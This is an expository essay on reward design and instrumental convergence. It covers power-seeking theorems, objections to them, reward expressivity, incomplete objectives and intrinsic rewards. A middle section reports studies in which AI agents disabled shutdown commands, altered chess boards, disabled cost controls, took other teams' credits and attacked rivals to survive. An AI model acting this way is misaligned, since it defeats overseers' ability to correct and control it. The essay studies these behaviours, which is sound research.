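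Suppose being off has the highest reward. If the designer swaps the rewards of being off and room A, room A becomes the best place, so the agent should stay on. Every reward function that makes being off best therefore has a partner that makes staying on best. The reverse isn't true, because if room B has the highest reward, it is still the best place after the same swap. Three different rewards can be arranged among the three places in six ways, and staying on is best in four of them.

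Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximise average reward. Suppose relabelling states turns one group of final outcomes into part of a larger group. Then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the larger group as favour the smaller one. With some further conditions, the theorem also covers outcomes in which the agent moves around or chance plays a part.

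They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To calculate the power of a state s, they average over many reward functions R:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the best return available from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence, and the factor in front turns the total into a reward per step. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, being off has a power of ½, because the agent gets whatever reward that state has. The hallway has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

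With n rooms instead of two, the probability that staying on is better for such random rewards is (1 − γ)/2 + γn/(n + 1). The table shows how it changes with the number of rooms and the discount factor:

| Rooms | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 58% | 65% | 67% |
| 9 | 50% | 70% | 86% | 90% |
| 99 | 50% | 75% | 94% | 99% |

An agent that considers only the next reward has no tendency to stay switched on, which is consistent with MONA's approach of making agents ignore later rewards. A far-sighted agent with many options has a strong tendency to stay on. In Pac-Man, for instance, a player who runs into a ghost can only remain at the "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Turner and colleagues conclude that under most reward functions it is best not to die immediately, even though most of these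 functions have nothing to do with Pac-Man's score.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns optimal policies in environments with finitely many states. Trained agents rarely have optimal policies, and they often can't observe the whole state. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over, but write that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

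"Most reward functions" also has a narrow meaning here, because every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally, whereas designers choose rewards for a purpose. In the small example, a designer could get the agent to accept being switched off by giving that state the highest reward, and this wouldn't contradict the theorem. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to write good rewards, but suspect it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful kinds of power-seeking.

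An action that leads to more power may still be best for only a minority of reward functions. Suppose one road leads directly to rooms A and B. Another leads directly to room C, and also to A and B after an extra step with no reward. The second road leaves more options open, but a far-sighted agent should take it only if C is the best room, which is true for a third of random reward functions. Turner and colleagues give an environment with the same proportions, where the choice that is better for two-thirds of reward functions has a power of ⅔ and the other has a power of ¾.

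The theorem also doesn't establish how an agent's search for power affects others. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but say they don't yet understand formally when one agent's search for power reduces the power of others.

### Gallow's objections and the replies

Gallow tests instrumental convergence by imagining a superintelligent agent whose desires are chosen at random. The agent may care about how it gets somewhere as well as where it ends up. He proves that in any single choice between two actions, with no later choices to consider, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is watering a garden.

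With three or more actions, some can be more likely than others, but only within limits. If there are three, the agent has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one, so none can have more than a 50% chance.

Gallow does find three biases. The agent tends to favour actions whose results are less uncertain, actions that preserve its desires, and actions that allow more choices later. His method gives the same result as the theorem in the two-room example, because going to the hallway lets the agent choose the better of two rooms. But he denies that preferring more choices amounts to preferring survival or resources.

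His counterexample is a form of Russian roulette. An agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. A game of up to ten rounds allows 11 plans, since the agent can take the safe option in any round or never take it. Only one of them avoids all risk. An agent with random desires that chooses a complete plan at the start is therefore much more likely to play the first round than to take the safe option.

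Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but most don't try to become billionaires because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Similarly, the cart in the pebble example is useful at any discount factor, but it is worth building only if the discount factor is high enough.

Other philosophers question other steps in the argument. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. The paper argues that an agent that gives up a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal of its own, because it no longer has that goal. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that an agent might want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, just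 as a state can seek power without trying to wipe out its rivals.

Defenders can reply that a designer's reward isn't a random draw. This weakens the theorem as a forecast, but it also weakens Gallow's objection, because a designer can work out what a particular reward favours. The pebble collector would avoid Gallow's roulette, since every round risks its future pebbles and earns it nothing. In general, if an agent keeps earning positive rewards while it is on and gets nothing once it is off, it loses reward by being switched off unless it gains something in exchange.

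*The Veto Variable* (2026), which uses instrumental convergence in its argument, concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of an incentive but not its strength isn't enough to predict behaviour. A designer therefore needs to estimate what the agent would gain from survival, resources or influence, and what it would have to give up to get them.

### Unrequested behaviours in current systems

Small simulations provide the clearest evidence that training can produce such behaviours. In Farquhar and colleagues' grid world, agents learned to block the camera, and the researchers could calculate that this increased the reward. Experiments on large language models are harder to interpret, because these models have also learned from human writing, including stories about machines that resist being switched off.

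Even so, several studies have found language models doing things nobody asked for that helped with a task. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with earlier research on apes' use of language, describes two of these studies. In one, agents playing chess against the program Stockfish occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially after being told that they couldn't win by normal play. In the other, models solving maths problems sometimes overwrote a command that would have shut them down, even when explicitly told not to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents behind a break-in during an evaluation that July seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation was scored.

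In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to measure such behaviour under more ordinary conditions. They gave ten models seven office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent had to save the results of a training run before a cost-control system ended it. It could export the results and request an extension, or disable the cost controls. In another task, the agent could prevent a budget shortfall by taking credits from a different team without approval.

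The researchers made eight versions of each task by changing one factor at a time, such as whether the agent knew someone was watching, whether the rules allowed the shortcut, and whether the official procedure worked. Each model attempted each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the computer's final state for signs of the shortcut, so the main results didn't depend on the models' own explanations.

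Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models took it in 57 of their runs (17%), while the other eight models took it in about 2% of theirs. The rules permitted the shortcut in two of the eight versions, so some of the 86 runs may not have broken any rule. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the researchers blocked the official procedure, but telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect.

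We would expect this pattern if the agents took shortcuts mainly to complete the task. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues use "instrumental" to describe the type of action, not its cause, and they don't claim that the agents were planning against anyone's interests. An agent that simply gives too much weight to finishing its task might behave the same way.

Experiments on survival are harder to interpret. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put pairs of agents in a simulation where they were running out of the energy they needed to stay alive. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt described the situation as a game. The other four models never attacked under either prompt. The reported averages and spreads fit six trials per condition, which would mean five attacks without the game description and one with it.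 If survival were simply a means to whatever goal an agent had, one would not expect the game description to make so much difference or the models to differ so widely.

A review from October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined two studies of self-preservation and called the evidence consistent but weak. One tested 16 models in acute crises where the model could preserve its goal only by taking a harmful action. The models may therefore have been solving the immediate problem, playing a role or following what they took to be instructions. Neither study looked for slower or subtler strategies, such as hiding abilities or gradually acquiring resources.

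One way to separate these explanations is to make the behaviour useless and see whether it stops. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues compared versions of their tasks in which a permitted shortcut helps with versions in which it doesn't. In a similar test, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept collecting keys they had no use for, which suggests that changing only the top-level reward may not remove a behaviour that an agent first learned as a means of earning that reward.

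## Choosing the top-level objective in an open environment

Unlike chess, Bailey's simulated animal comes with no rules from which a designer can take a measure of success. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that reinforcement learning has succeeded on closed problems with a single precise reward, but not yet on the real world's open-ended problems, which have many rewards, most of them seemingly ill-defined.

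### Why examples of good behaviour don't settle the objective

One might hope to avoid the choice by pointing to an animal that lives well and working out what it is after. Three hypothetical lives show the difficulty:

| Life | Years survived | Surviving offspring | New places visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in a den | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Settles and breeds | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Wanders | 3 | 1 | 60 |

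A reward for survival favours the den, one for offspring favours the settled life, and one for novelty favours the wanderer. If the designer picks the settled life as the good example, a reward of 1 per year plus k per offspring fits that choice for any k above 2.8, because the settled life's 6 + 5k is then more than the den's 20. But the choice of k still affects how other lives rank. An animal that leaves six offspring and dies after two years scores slightly below the settled life when k = 3, with 20 against 21, but above it when k = 300, with 1,802 against 1,506.

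More examples would narrow the range of k, but an open environment keeps producing choices that no example covers. Some reward functions also fit any set of examples. If the reward is zero at every step, all policies have the same return, so any behaviour is optimal.

### What each candidate would reward at its extreme

A capable agent pursues its objective much further than the designer did when imagining it, so it helps to ask what each candidate would favour if nothing else counted:

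| Objective | What earns reward | Behaviour at the extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Each further day alive | Hides in the safest place with food and never breeds |
| Surviving offspring | Each offspring that lives long enough to count | Breeds as much as possible, at any cost to itself or other animals |
| Novelty | Unfamiliar situations | Leaves reliable food and mates behind, or watches noise |
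| Set points | Bringing bodily variables closer to target values | Rests wherever its body is in balance |
| Open options (empowerment) | Having many different outcomes within reach | Gathers control and avoids anything it can't undo |
| Money or engagement | Income, clicks or viewing time | Sells or shows whatever brings in the most, including addictive or false material |
| Human approval | Good ratings | Does what looks good to the rater, including flattery and hiding faults |

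An agent whose top-level objective is survival can always improve its odds, even though the objective looks modest. An animal with a 99.9% chance of surviving each day can expect to live about 1,000 days, and one with a 99.99% chance about 10,000. If survival is the animal's only goal, leaving the den to find a mate adds risk and gains it nothing.

Using the number of surviving offspring as the objective avoids this problem, since an animal that only hides leaves none. But the designer still has to decide how long an offspring must live to count. If a week is enough, the animal may do best by producing many weak young, but if the offspring must reach breeding age, it may do better with a few that it feeds well.

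Set points come from theories of homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps variables such as temperature and water close to target values. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) combine the distances of these variables from their targets into one number, the drive, and define reward as the decrease in drive. In a simple version with straight-line distance, an animal that is 4 units short of energy and 3 units short of water has a drive of √(16 + 9) = 5. Eating 4 units of energy lowers the drive to 3, which gives a reward of 2. If the animal were already at both set points, eating those 4 units would raise the drive from 0 to 4, which gives a reward of −4.

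This reward resembles a potential-based shaping reward with minus the drive as the potential, except that it lacks the discount factor γ in front of the new potential. The difference matters. If D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives at successive steps, the discounted return is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Because γ is missing from its usual place in the reward, the animal does best by lowering its drive quickly and keeping it low. If γ were there, the later drives would cancel and the reward would not affect which behaviour is best.

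The drive can't fall below zero, so this objective has an upper limit, unlike money. But an animal in perfect balance has no reason to breed unless the designer adds a drive for that too. Someone also has to choose the set points. Hamidi and Deacon (2026) point out in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that homeostatic theories ultimately rely on evolution to explain where the set points came from.

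Empowerment is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of action can carry about the state it ends up in:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(a; s′)

Here p(a) is the probability of each action, and I(a; s′) measures, in bits, how much knowing the action reveals about the next state s′. If actions have deterministic results, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different next states the agent can reach. In the three-step corridor, the agent can reach two next states from each cell before the goal, so E is 1 bit there. The goal ends the episode, so E is 0 bits there, and an agent rewarded only for empowerment would never enter it. Open options are valuable to most agents because they will eventually take one, but this objective does not reward taking one.

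Money and engagement are attractive objectives because a designer can measure them every day. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives content recommendation as perhaps the clearest case of harm from such a measure. Ranking posts by engagement contributes to clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarisation, because engagement is only loosely related to truth or to time well spent.

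None of these candidates is safe to pursue without limit, which suggests combining several of them. That raises the question of whether a single reward can express the combination.

### Whether one number can express the aim

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that there are tasks no Markov reward function can express. A Markov reward depends only on the present step, not on what happened before. In one of the paper's definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward function expresses the task if every acceptable policy is optimal and every other policy is worse.

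Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions. In a version of it, an agent goes back and forth between two rooms, and in each room it presses button 1 or button 2. The designer wants it to press different buttons in the two rooms and doesn't mind which is which. Let the buttons earn x₁ and x₂ in the first room and y₁ and y₂ in the second. Over one round, ignoring the discount, the four policies earn:

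| Buttons pressed | Acceptable? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | Yes | x₁ + y₂ |
| 2, then 1 | Yes | x₂ + y₁ |
| 1, then 1 | No | x₁ + y₁ |
| 2, then 2 | No | x₂ + y₂ |

The two acceptable policies together earn x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + y₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever rewards the designer chooses. Discounting doesn't change this, because it only multiplies the second room's rewards by a constant. For the same reason, no Markov reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid if the state records only the agent's position.

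The problem also arises outside puzzles. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, and in nearly every setting they found some sets that no reward matched. The share of sets with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

A designer can often work around the limit. In the two rooms, the designer can easily reward only "1, then 2" without losing anything that matters to them. Or the state can include the last button pressed, so that the reward can depend on it. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that, given a task and a fully known environment, either finds a matching reward or shows that none exists.

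They also show, more troublingly for open environments, that a task can have a matching reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them. The designer may therefore need to know exactly which environment the agent will operate in, which nobody knows in an open environment.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask what a goal must be like for a reward to express it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, and prove that a Markov reward can express it if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

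| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two outcomes, one is preferable or both are equally good |
| Transitivity | Preferences never go round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't reverse the preference between them |
| Continuity | If one outcome is best and another worst, some gamble between them is exactly as good as any outcome in the middle |
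| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1 |

The first four are standard in the theory of rational choice. The fifth gives the value of a history its familiar form. If a step t comes before a history h, then

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where the discount factor γ(t) may differ from step to step. The two-button task breaks this condition. After button 1 the designer prefers button 2, and after button 2 the designer prefers button 1. Multiplying a difference by a factor between 0 and 1 can shrink it but can't reverse it.

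Limits on risk can violate independence. Hamidi and Deacon give the example of an animal that must gather food while keeping its average risk below a limit. Suppose a safe place offers 1 meal a day with no danger, and a risky place offers 3 meals a day with a 10% chance of attack. If the average risk may be at most 5%, the animal must choose the safe place. Now suppose a coin flip decides each day whether the animal goes to the safe place or to a place it chose in advance. If it chose the safe place, it still gets 1 meal a day. If it chose the risky place, it gets 2 meals a day on average at an average risk of 5%, which is allowed, so its preference reverses.

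No penalty for danger can reproduce this goal. If each percentage point of risk subtracts p meals, the risky place is worth 3 − 10p meals. The animal should always go there when p is below 0.2 and never when p is above 0.2. At exactly 0.2, it has no reason to prefer the half-and-half plan to any other.

Defenders of the five conditions could reply that a budget for average risk is an odd goal. If a 10% chance of attack is too dangerous today, it is hard to see why it becomes acceptable because a coin might have landed the other way. This reply is persuasive for an animal with one life, but less so for a designer with a thousand robots, who may reasonably budget for the average number of accidents.

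Completeness is more contentious. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject goals that can't be compared or measured on a common scale. Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution produces such goals, since there is no fact about whether grass or grasshoppers are better. This is a good objection to ranking all living things by one score, but it has less force against a reward for one animal, which is only one kind of organism and still has to choose between two burrows.

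People's actual choices often break the standard conditions too. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, and that their theorem concerns goals people can state rationally. Under this distinction, the choices don't count against the theorem, but observed behaviour becomes an even less reliable guide to what people want. A goal can also meet all five conditions and still be bad, as with an insatiable desire for round pebbles.

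### Several rewards and the trade-off between them

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue that an agent should receive several separate rewards. They are replying to Silver and colleagues, who wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues agree but point out that weighted sums miss some reasonable compromises.

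For example, suppose one driving policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, a second scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and a third scores 4 for both. If speed has a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w, the policies' weighted totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so the balanced policy never has the highest total. But a designer who judges each policy by its lower score would choose the balanced one.

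Separate rewards can also express tasks that no single Markov reward can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some group of rewards can pick out that set. In the two rooms, one reward can count presses of button 1 and another presses of button 2. The designer accepts only policies that earn at least 1 from each reward per round. According to Bowling and colleagues, goals of this kind always violate at least one of their five conditions.

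Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that animals don't trade off their aims at a fixed rate. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, and food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one. Hamidi and Deacon, who otherwise sympathise with this view, don't think that this alone rules out a single reward, because the state can include how hungry the animal is.

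The practical case is stronger, because an agent that has learned about each reward separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, and people can see which aim it sacrificed. Vamplew and colleagues describe a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory. If the system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, it can detect that it hasn't learned the right trade-off and ask someone, or shut down if there is time.

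However, an agent can follow only one policy at a time, so something has to settle the trade-off. Vamplew and colleagues accept this and suggest using a utility function. The designer who chose the balanced driving policy by its lower score also used a single number, though not a weighted sum. If the rewards are kept separate, someone still has to make the choice, but they can make it later and inspect and revise it more easily.

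### What leaving something out costs

Economists study a similar problem in delegation, where an employer relies on someone whose interests may differ from the employer's. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats an incompletely defined objective as a case of this problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares such objectives to contracts, which are always incomplete because foreseeing every circumstance is impossible or too expensive. It recommends expecting rewards to be incomplete and designing accordingly.

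Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell calculate how much harm can result from leaving something out of an agent's objective. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and is better off with more of each. Resources are limited, so the possible states s are those for which C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with every attribute. The person can include only some of the attributes in the agent's objective, and the agent then increases those for as long as it can.

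Their main example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The person's utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. The table adds hypothetical starting values and assumes that the system raises the two rewarded attributes equally, lowers the other two equally, and can't push any of them below zero:

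| Revenue and engagement quality, each | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity and well-being, each | 7 | 6.40 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Score that the system maximises | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 14.14 |
| What the person cares about | 16 | 18.81 | 20 | 16 | 14.14 |

At first the system does good, because revenue and engagement quality started too low, and a designer who tested it then would be pleased. Later the total falls and ends up lower than it began.

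The damage stops there only because the attributes cannot fall below zero. Suppose instead that a person values a + b, that resources require eᵃ + eᵇ ≤ 2, and that both attributes start at 0. An agent rewarded only for a can raise it to 0.690 by lowering b to −5. Lowering b by another 5 adds only about 0.003 to a, but this still increases the agent's reward.

The general theorem covers cases like this. An agent with an incomplete objective eventually pushes utility below any given level, however low, if the possible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set and an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Among the states in that set, one has the highest score on the agent's objective. From there, the agent can slightly reduce an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one. The new state scores higher than every state in the set, so the highest-scoring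 state overall must lie outside it.

This result depends on strong assumptions. The agent has to keep optimising without limit and without being corrected. Lowering an omitted attribute must also always free resources for the rewarded ones, which isn't true when they support each other. A factory rewarded for output might look after its workers' health because sick workers produce less. The theorem also doesn't establish when the decline begins, so it gives much more reason to distrust a fixed objective over a long period than to think a particular one is already doing harm.

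Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the agent to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that any improvement in its score is a real improvement. But the agent would then have to protect many things that nobody has listed. The second is for the person to revise the objective at regular intervals, each time mentioning the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the extra utility per unit of resources. In the recommendation example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value. The sensitivities of revenue and engagement quality start at 0.5, compared with 0.07 for the other two attributes. When all four attributes reach 5, for a total of 20, their sensitivities are equal and the person should stop the system.

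Revision works in the model only if the agent changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks and doesn't waste resources. The person also has to know which attributes matter most at each moment, so they need a good idea of the complete objective, even though they never write all of it down.

### Learning the objective from human judgements

Many designers of language models have people compare answers instead of writing the objective themselves. A network called a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, usually with the formula that Müller and Kudenko used for pairs of camera images. In that formula, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. The designers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

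Choosing the objective then means choosing the raters and the question they answer. If 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, the blunt answer scores higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An agent that only maximises the score would be blunt every time, so the 40% would have no influence on its behaviour. Asking "Which answer is more helpful?" rather than "Which answer is more honest?" could also change the scores.

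Silver and Sutton object to these rewards because the rater usually judges an action before seeing its results, which they call prejudgement. For example, an expert may approve a cake recipe without tasting the cake. An agent trained this way can't discover strategies that the rater doesn't appreciate, so Silver and Sutton expect its performance to reach a ceiling.

Farquhar and colleagues' MONA method depends on this feature, and it stopped working in the loan experiment when the researchers based approval on outcomes. Whether it is better to judge actions or their results depends on how easily the agent can influence the results people see.

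### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer meant. Designers test a reward in situations they have thought of, so it is reliable there but may be meaningless elsewhere.

The method describes behaviour by its features, such as the number of steps on grass, and a reward function by the weight it gives to each feature. If the designer's true weights are w\*, the probability of writing the weights w̃ is proportional to

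exp(β w\* · φ̃)

where φ̃ stands for the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Designers are therefore likely to write rewards that work well in training by their own standards. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the written weights to the probable true ones.

In the main example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a designer trains a robot on maps of dirt and grass, and the robot later meets lava. No training behaviour involved lava, so the written reward provides no evidence about it, and the agent keeps its initial beliefs about lava. Suppose the agent considers three weights for each cell of lava, −10, 0 and +10, equally likely. A shortcut through two cells of lava saves steps worth 3, so compared with the detour it is worth −17, 3 or 23. The average is 3, so an agent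 that maximises the average drives into the lava. Their agent instead plans for the worst of the plausible rewards, so it takes the detour.

They tested this on simulated maps where lava covered 5% of the ground. In the simple versions, where the robot could identify each type of ground, it reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took the reward literally often did not. When two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree, the first robot went to targets that both recognised. Avoiding lava was much harder when the robot had to rely on a classifier trained only on the familiar types of ground, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

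The same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. In an open environment, where new things keep appearing, an agent that avoids all of them might never find a better source of food. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask the designer, but this requires a designer who is available and knows the answer.

The method also can't recover an aim that is missing from the agent's candidate rewards. Someone has to choose those candidates, the starting beliefs and how cautious the agent should be. The choice of zero point affects what the agent does too. If the designer gives one action features that are all zero, an agent planning for the worst case will choose it unless the alternative is better under every plausible reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring rewards against typical behaviour in training, a baseline they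 had to choose themselves.

### Rewards from the world, chosen by the user

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn mainly from rewards based on what happens after they act. They call these rewards grounded and list dozens of possible signals, including profit, exam results, energy use, likes and carbon dioxide levels. A person's report can also be grounded if it concerns a result, such as whether a cake tasted good.

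They acknowledge that an agent pursuing one such signal wouldn't do what users ask. They therefore propose a neural network that selects and combines signals according to the user's goal. If a user wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might be an exam score. The user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts the reward. In this way, a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning.

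This is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of revising the objective at intervals, and both depend on the revisions coming soon enough. A fitness reward made of three signals leaves out sore knees and evenings with friends. The user can correct the reward if they notice the damage in time and connect it to the agent's advice. They will be too late if the agent changes their life faster than they can judge the changes.

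Silver and Sutton's proposal also fixes the top-level objective. They describe optimisation on two levels, with the user's feedback at the top and the grounded signals below, so the objective is user satisfaction, a form of human approval. An agent could increase that satisfaction by making the user fitter, but also by praising them or lowering their expectations. A user may also be satisfied with something that harms other people, and the designer has to decide whether that satisfaction counts.

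*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post replying to Silver and Sutton, agrees that agents need signals from real results but objects that people learn a great deal from one another through language. This is a fair point about how agents learn, but it doesn't help much in choosing their top-level objective unless the designer also decides whose words the agent should take as guidance.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a more basic criticism in *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. In the discussion of the essay, he explains that he is concerned with future agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. He thinks these could be "sociopathic", and that it makes little difference whether they deliberately pursue reward or just find ruthless behaviour natural. He isn't extrapolating from the cheating of recent language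 models, which he expects companies to fix by ordinary debugging. One commenter is less confident about debugging and expects patches to hold in every case that developers test but fail in more extreme ones.

Byrnes suggests studying the innate drives behind human kindness, such as the wish to feel liked or admired, and building something similar into an agent's reward. Programmers could then adjust the strength of each drive. He presents this as possibly the least bad option and doesn't claim to have a complete plan.

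Other participants in the discussion object that agents wanting admiration might form a group and admire one another endlessly, and that the world might change faster than programmers can edit the drives. Byrnes compares handing the future to such agents with handing it to the next generation of people, whose choices we can't predict either. A critic replies that people have been able to accept this because later generations could repair earlier mistakes, but that powerful AI might make some mistakes permanent.

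Even if the approach works, the programmers would have to decide which drives to copy and how strong to make them. Nobody chose the drives that people have or set their strength; they evolved because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

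## Deriving an agent's inner rewards from survival and offspring

People learn from hunger, pain, curiosity and the pleasure of company, inner signals they have because these helped earlier generations leave offspring. A designer can copy this with two levels. At the upper level, the designer scores whole lifetimes by a fitness measure, such as the number of surviving offspring, and uses the scores to choose between reward functions. At the lower level, each agent learns from the reward function it starts life with. The fitness measure can be very sparse because no agent has to learn from it.

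### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the best inner reward by its results. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, later wrote the definition as a formula. With M for an environment, it is

r\* = argmax over r in R of 𝔼[F(h)], where M ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩

Here R is the set of candidate reward functions, and P is a probability distribution over the environments that matter. To score a reward function r, the designer draws an environment M from P and lets the agent A learn there for a lifetime with r as its reward. The fitness function F then assigns a single number to the whole resulting history h. The designer repeats this many times and averages the numbers. The best reward function, r\*, has the highest average.

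The set R includes the reward function that rewards fitness as it accrues, for example by giving 1 for each birth. The best reward function in R therefore does at least as well as that one, and may do better.

Suppose an agent lives for 10,000 steps in the 20-step corridor, where a wrong move sends it back to the start, and its fitness is the number of times it reaches the goal. If it is rewarded only for arriving, with 1 each time, it has only about a 0.5% chance of arriving even once. If it also receives the shaping rewards described earlier, it first arrives after about 126 steps and can go on to arrive nearly 500 times. A search for the reward function that yields the highest fitness would therefore pick the second, although fitness counts only arrivals. In a lifetime of 100 million steps, the choice would hardly matter, because the agent rewarded only for arriving would learn the route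 after about 4.2 million steps and then arrive just as often as the other.

### A reward for water when only food counts

Singh, Lewis and Barto tested the idea in the hungry-thirsty world, where an agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Fitness was the number of steps on which the agent wasn't hungry. Each agent learned by Q-learning for 75,000 steps, and the corners that held food and water varied from one lifetime to another. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each with four values between −1 and 1:

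| | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Fed but thirsty | Fed, not thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best inner reward | −0.05 | −0.01 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Drinking doesn't directly increase fitness, but the best inner reward function gives a hungry agent an extra penalty of 0.04 when it is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had this kind of penalty. Drinking increases fitness only if the agent then walks to the food and eats, and Q-learning is slow to pass credit from eating back to drinking. With the penalty, drinking immediately improves the agent's reward.

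Fitness depended heavily on the size of the penalty and peaked at 0.04. Some reward functions led agents to avoid thirst at the expense of eating often enough. Participant A's function, from Booth and colleagues' study of human designers, used a penalty of 1.3, more than 30 times the value at which fitness peaked.

Negative rewards helped partly by encouraging exploration. A reward of 1 when fed and 0 otherwise did very poorly, and a fitness-based reward with a negative value for hungry steps did better. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent's initial estimates were close to zero, so it rated untried actions above those that had already brought a negative reward.

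The best inner reward also depends on the learning algorithm, which is why A appears in the formula. In the hungry-thirsty world, the policy-gradient methods that Booth and colleagues tested did best with the sparse reward, so no single inner reward is best there for every learner.

### Play before there is anything to eat

In a second experiment, the agent's food was in two boxes. It had to open a closed box and eat on the very next step, before the prey escaped. An open box closed again with a probability of 10% per step. In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so nothing it did in the first half of its life could raise its fitness. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions:

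| Situation | Best inner reward | Best fitness-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fed, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box half open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, any other situation | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best inner reward gave a hungry agent slightly more reward for opening a box than for doing anything else. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and learning the way between them. When food appeared, they could use it at once, while agents with the fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

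The agents with the best inner reward also ran back and forth between the boxes. An open box took ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other box usually took fewer, so running between them gave the agents more food than waiting. The agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

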